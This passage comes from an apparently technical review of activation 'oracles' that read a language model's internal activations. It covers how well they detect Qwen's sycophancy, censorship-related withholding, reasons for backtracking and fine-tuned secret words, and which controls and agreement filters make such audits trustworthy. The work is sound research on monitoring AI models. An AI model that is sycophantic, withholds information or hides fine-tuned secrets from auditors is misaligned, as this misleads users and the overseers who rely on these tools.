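The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then edited earlier steps to change Qwen's reason for backtracking, while leaving the tokens at the read positions unchanged. In one case, Qwen was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit had it check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words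 "units digit" appeared just before the read positions. Every correct update repeated a nearby keyword like this.

The other confound appeared in questions about topics censored in China. The oracle correctly identified when Qwen was withholding information, for example about Tiananmen Square. But an ordinary Qwen that read only the transcript did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle's own weights also contain the facts, and its training had apparently loosened the censorship.

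Some results were also positive. Given four possible reasons for backtracking, the oracle chose the right one in 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a model given only the tokens at the read positions, a difference of three questions (author's arithmetic). A more encouraging result came from steering Qwen slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected the change at a strength where a reader of the output found nothing unusual. Explainers are meant for this kind of detection, but an added vector is a cruder signal than anything a model would normally produce.

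### A signal behind the constant "No"

Bauer and colleagues replied that the sycophancy result was largely a matter of scoring. The tendency of Qwen-based oracles to answer "No", mentioned earlier, gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test whatever else they have detected. The probabilities behind the answers may still differ between cases. Let s be the oracle's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". The area under the curve (AUC) is then

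$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{+} > s_{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{+} = s_{-})$$

where s₊ comes from a random sycophantic case and s₋ from a random case without sycophancy. It is the probability that the sycophantic case gets the higher score. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose two sycophantic cases score −1 and −3, and two non-sycophantic cases score −2 and −4. All four scores are below zero, so the oracle answers "No" each time and is right twice. But if each sycophantic case is paired with each non-sycophantic one, the sycophantic case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −1.5 would make three of the four answers right.

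On the sycophancy task, the original oracle answered "No" every time and had an accuracy of 0.50. Its AUC was 0.83, though, so the activations evidently helped it separate the cases. An auditor who only reads the answers would miss this signal, and using it requires labelled examples to set the cut-off.

The reply also doesn't refute the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had reported AUC too. They found an AUC of 0.60 when the oracle read the whole reply. But they tested only ten conversations with the hint and ten without, which gives a standard error of about 0.13 (author's arithmetic, from a standard approximation). The true value could be anywhere from chance to about 0.85, so a larger test is needed to tell whether the two results conflict.

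Bauer and colleagues objected that an oracle given too few activations looks worse on backtracking than it is, and pointed to the rise from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 described earlier. But 2.10 is still low, and the text-only Qwen3-8B that the oracle beat is a modest baseline, since an auditor would normally give the text to a much stronger model.

### AObench and the improved recipe

To measure progress on these complaints, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests. They include sycophancy, backtracking, missing information, hidden numbers, the secret word and the persona questions. In another, the oracle must predict which answer the subject model would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning. Others check whether the oracle's answers are specific, whether they contain invented details, and whether the oracle recognises the problem's general topic,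 which some oracles had failed to do when they confused ice cubes with hen houses.

One test considered especially promising gives the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only decodes the tokens will fail this test, which is a general form of the missing-information task.

Scores are adjusted for chance, usually by

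$$s = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where a is the accuracy and c the accuracy expected from guessing. The full recipe, with new questions, text written by the subject, five read layers and stronger injection, raised the average from 0.244 to 0.435. If all the tests were balanced yes/no questions, that would correspond to a rise from 62% to 72% accuracy (author's arithmetic). Most of the individual tests improved, so the gain doesn't depend on one of them.

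The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The hallucination score dropped at first with the new questions, then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, improving with every further change. Even the best oracle is therefore still vague by the first measure and often invents details, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tried to remove these faults through training. Preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, was unstable and often made the oracle give nearly the same answer to everything. Reinforcement learning with a judge model that rewarded specific, plausible answers improved results on some tests and worsened them on others. The main obstacle was that the judge couldn't reliably recognise a good answer.

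*Faithful Activation Verbalization* also uses preference training to reduce hallucinations, with rewards from Qwen3-32B. It evaluates explainers by comparing their answers with the source text. This catches invented details, but an explainer can score better just by reconstructing the text more accurately, so a better score isn't evidence that it decodes anything else from the activations.

### A model that reads only the text

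Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the oracle's tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed similarly to the oracle, which is a troubling result for activation explainers, though Bauer and colleagues don't want to present it as strong evidence. They suggest that because an oracle starts as a copy of the subject, a text-only copy can compute the same activations itself as it reads.

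If a careful experiment confirmed this on all tasks, monitoring a model whose text is available anyway would no longer be a reason to train explainers. Researchers might still want to know whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, which they can't determine from the text alone. The argument also applies only while the text-only model and the subject have the same weights, because a copy of the original model can't work out a secret that later fine-tuning put into the subject.

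Secret-word models test this exception directly. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, three models were fine-tuned from the same original, each with a different secret word, and given the same message. The original model's autoencoder, left unchanged, produced a different answer from each model's activations. Text inversion would have produced the same answer all three times because the text was identical.

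Such a test still needs a check for words that the explainer overuses. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* counts how often the explanations for each secret-word model mention the other models' words. Most of these false mentions were rare, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for models with a different secret. Even if every explanation for the real "book" model contained the word, a mention would multiply the odds that the secret is "book" by only 2.5 (author's arithmetic). Without this count, "book" would have looked like one of the method's best successes.

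### Controls and what they cost

Most of the necessary controls take little compute because they only repeat the test with a different input. The table assumes a subject model with 8 billion parameters and 1,000 test questions of 150 tokens each, including the source text. One run of the test takes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, less than 0.1% of an oracle's training compute. All the costs are this report's own calculations, at $3 per GPU-hour.

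| Control | A high score means that | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained explainer | training added little | one run |
| No activations | the question gives the answer away | less than one run |
| Swapped activations | the answer hardly depends on the input | one run, or less with stored activations |
| Text-only model | an auditor could simply read the text | about one run |
| Text-only model with the same training | activations add nothing beyond the text | about 15 GPU-hours, $45 |
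| Linear probe | the activations contain the property | about 1 GPU-hour, $3, plus labels |
| Ten samples per question | not a score, but a measure of stability | up to ten runs |

Excluding the two controls that need training, the extra runs together take about 1% of the compute used to train the oracle.

1. Ask all the questions with the right activations and record the accuracy. For yes/no questions, also compute the AUC.
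2. Switch off the explainer's LoRA and ask again, to see what the training contributed.
3. Leave out the activations. If accuracy barely falls, the questions are too easy to guess.
4. Restore the activations but exchange them between examples, keeping each question and its correct answer in place. The accuracy lost in the exchange is the part that depended on the activations.
5. Give the source text and the question to an ordinary copy of the subject, then to the strongest model available.
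6. If the explainer fails, train a linear probe on the same activations.

In step 3, an explainer may score low only because it always received activations in training and behaves oddly without them. Training a second explainer on the same examples without activations avoids this problem. It doesn't require running the subject model, so it takes about 6 GPU-hours, or $19. In the activation-patching experiments described earlier, an explainer trained this way did almost as well as one with activations.

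The exchange in step 4 can rule out different explanations depending on which activations are swapped. Swapping activations between unrelated texts, as in the quick check described earlier, reveals guessing, but an explainer that reconstructs the text from the activations will still pass. If the two texts have the same tokens at the read positions, recovering those tokens doesn't help the explainer, though the activations can still carry information about nearby words, as happened with "units digit". The strictest version uses one text and two subject models that learned different facts. If the answer changes correctly, neither the text nor the explainer's own knowledge can account for the change.

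That version takes more compute because researchers must first create the subjects. Three passes over Karvonen and colleagues' persona texts take roughly 3 GPU-hours at the speed of their oracle run. Millicent Li and colleagues list 96 GPU-hours for each of their subjects, with ten passes. Their models for reconstructing text took another 96 to 192 GPU-hours each. Most projects can avoid that step by using the original text in step 5.

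The text-only model in the fifth row of the table needs more compute than the oracle because it runs a full forward and backward pass over each source text, while the oracle's subject runs only part of a forward pass. The estimate assumes source texts of 100 tokens, and longer texts would increase the compute almost in proportion. Since Bauer and colleagues leave the question open, this control is the one most worth running in any project that proposes explainers for monitoring.

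A probe's accuracy is a useful standard for explainers, since the narrowly trained oracles described earlier matched it but never clearly beat it. If an explainer is much less accurate than a probe, it is missing information that is demonstrably in the activations. If both fail, the information may be absent or may need more than a linear classifier to extract. At 3 cents per label, 1,000 labelled examples cost $30 for each property, so probes are practical controls for only a few important questions.

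### Repeated sampling

These controls don't show whether one particular answer is right. To test an answer, an auditor can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the answers are worded. An answer based on a strong signal in the activations should recur, whereas guesses should vary.

Bauer and colleagues tested filtering by agreement on the secret-word task. Without filtering, 46.6% of the answers were right. They then drew ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. At these rates, 1,000 items would yield 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones without filtering, and about 183 right and 11 wrong with it (author's arithmetic).

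| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 183 | 11 | 194 |
| Discarded | 283 | 523 | 806 |
| All | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

The filter removes 98% of the wrong answers, but also 61% of the right ones. It takes about 52 generated answers for each item that survives. The filter suits an auditor looking for a few reliable leads, but one who must not miss anything should also look at the discarded answers, since more than a third are right.

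The oracle's accuracy also varies greatly between items. If each draw had the same 46.6% chance of being right on every item, only about 3.5% of items would produce eight or more right answers out of ten. In fact, 18.3% produced a right answer that passed the filter (author's arithmetic). The oracle evidently finds a clear signal on some items and little on many others.

Torrielli examined whether agreement among an oracle's samples can serve as a probability. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The study compared five scores on four oracles for the secret-word task. For freely worded answers, the share of twenty samples that agreed was the best calibrated score, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the amount of randomness in sampling. With more labelled data, rescaling the probability the oracle assigned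 to its answer gave about equally good calibration and needed only one generation.

Asking the oracle how confident it was didn't work on any of the four. In one example, its stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement between samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The largest Qwen oracle's stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

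When an auditor can list the possible answers beforehand, it is better to have the oracle score each one than answer in free text. Scoring raised accuracy for all four oracles, more than doubling it in the best case, and separated right from wrong answers better than any other method. In free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the actual word, and a fixed list excludes them. But the method always returns an answer from the list, so it will be wrong if the true answer is missing.

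Checking for agreement also misses systematic errors, because they can be as stable as decoded facts. An explainer that answers 10 or 12 to every arithmetic problem, or finds "book" in every model, could easily pass an 80% agreement filter. Before trusting an answer that passes, an auditor should therefore ask the same question about activations from unrelated inputs. If the answer stays the same, it probably comes from the explainer's biases rather than from the subject model.
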